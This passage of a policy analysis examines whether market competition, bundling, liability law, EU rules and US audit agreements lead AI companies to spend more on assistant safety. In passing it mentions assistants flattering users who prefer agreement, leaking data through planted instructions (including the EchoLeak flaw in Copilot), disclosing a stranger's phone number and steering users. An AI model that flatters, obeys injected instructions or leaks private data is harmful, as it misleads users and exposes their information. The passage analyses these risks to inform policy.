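The evidence on competition is better in other industries, where researchers could measure harm directly. In the 1990s, hospitals in Britain's National Health Service competed for public contracts. Buyers could see prices and waiting times but had little information about death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals facing more competition cut their waiting times, but more of their heart-attack patients died.

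A 2006 reform in England had the opposite result. It encouraged patients to choose their hospital, and hospitals received fixed prices, so they could not compete on price. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, found that patients became less likely to die where hospitals faced more competition, and that treatment cost no more.

Customers sometimes want the unsafe product. Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests, even though other people breathe the exhaust. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 American vehicle-inspection businesses. Businesses with more local competitors passed cars more often and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

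More competition could make flattery worse, as with the emissions tests, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the model that agreed with them. It would probably reduce slow or clumsy answers, as it does waiting times, because people notice them. It may do little about leaks and planted instructions until someone publishes comparable results, because these are hard for people to compare, as death rates were in the 1990s.

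### Why none of this isolates bundling

Companies that bundle assistants differ from those that don't in many other ways, including their age, their country, how they earn money and how capable their models are. Any of these could explain a difference in safety. Hospitals and inspection garages don't bundle anything comparable to an assistant.

The same model often serves people who chose it and people who did not. Gemini opens from the home button on many Android phones, but people also choose to visit its website. Google's safety work on the model benefits both groups, so a safety rating of Gemini cannot show what Google would have spent on safety without a phone platform.

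A better study would track several companies' safety spending before and after they bundled an assistant, and compare it with spending at similar companies that did not bundle one. The platform owners do not appear to publish these figures. Apple's decision to keep Siri AI off EU iPhones allows a useful comparison of outcomes for users with and without the assistant. However, that comparison cannot show how bundling changed Apple's spending, because Apple develops the assistant for all countries together.

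### Liability

Courts can make an owner pay for harm even if no users leave. In the illustration, raising the large captive firm's loss from $150 million to $500 million would increase its safety spending from $20 million to about $80 million and cut its risk from 33% to 10%. These sums are realistic for a company of Meta's size. New Mexico alone won $942 million from Meta, though mostly over social media rather than chatbots.

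Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist releases its product at the right time if its share of the liability for harm equals its share of the total benefit, which is its profit plus its users' benefit. If users gain four times as much as the company earns, it should bear a fifth of the harm. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. With two competitors, even the right level of liability may not stop both from releasing too early.

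The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims over chatbots against companies including OpenAI and Google. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, such as overpaying for a hotel that an assistant recommended.

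Liability also requires a victim who knows about the harm. The person whose number Meta AI gave to Barry Smethurst could find out, because strangers might call. Few people steered by a chatbot would realize it and see a reason to sue.

### European duties and American audits

Regulation can require safety work before anyone is hurt. Under article 55 of the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report on them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that such rules raise the minimum for all companies at once, so a careful company is less likely to lose business to a careless one. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers safety spending. But it has no effect if companies already exceed it, and the supplier may leave the market if the standard is too strict.

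The EU's Digital Services Act adds duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the Commission designates them. They have to assess and reduce the risks their services create and pay for a yearly independent audit. Because these duties depend on user numbers, they are well suited to near-monopoly platforms. But the Act's rules for platforms generally do not cover private messaging, so they apply more clearly to an assistant in Instagram's public features than to one in a WhatsApp chat.

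The United States has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that January dates for control standards and board reviews will follow.

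The accord is not binding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes. It has no penalties and does not require the companies to publish the results. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays, and whose findings stay private, has some incentive to please the company so that it is hired again.

Gan also doubts that audits would slow the race. If audits led each of three laboratories to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on research speed would lower it to about 4%. These percentages come from a deliberately bleak scenario, but the doubt is reasonable, since a company with better safeguards may decide it is safe to go faster.

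The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names the companies that met the task force, and Apple and Microsoft are not among them. Apple refined its models using Gemini's answers, so an audit of Google might find some faults that Siri AI shares. But it would not examine Apple's own training or the access Apple gives Siri AI to people's messages. An audit of another company's model also might not have found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot.

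Congress is considering stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Such a regulator would probably concentrate on catastrophic risks, and could approve a model without checking which shops an assistant built on it recommends.
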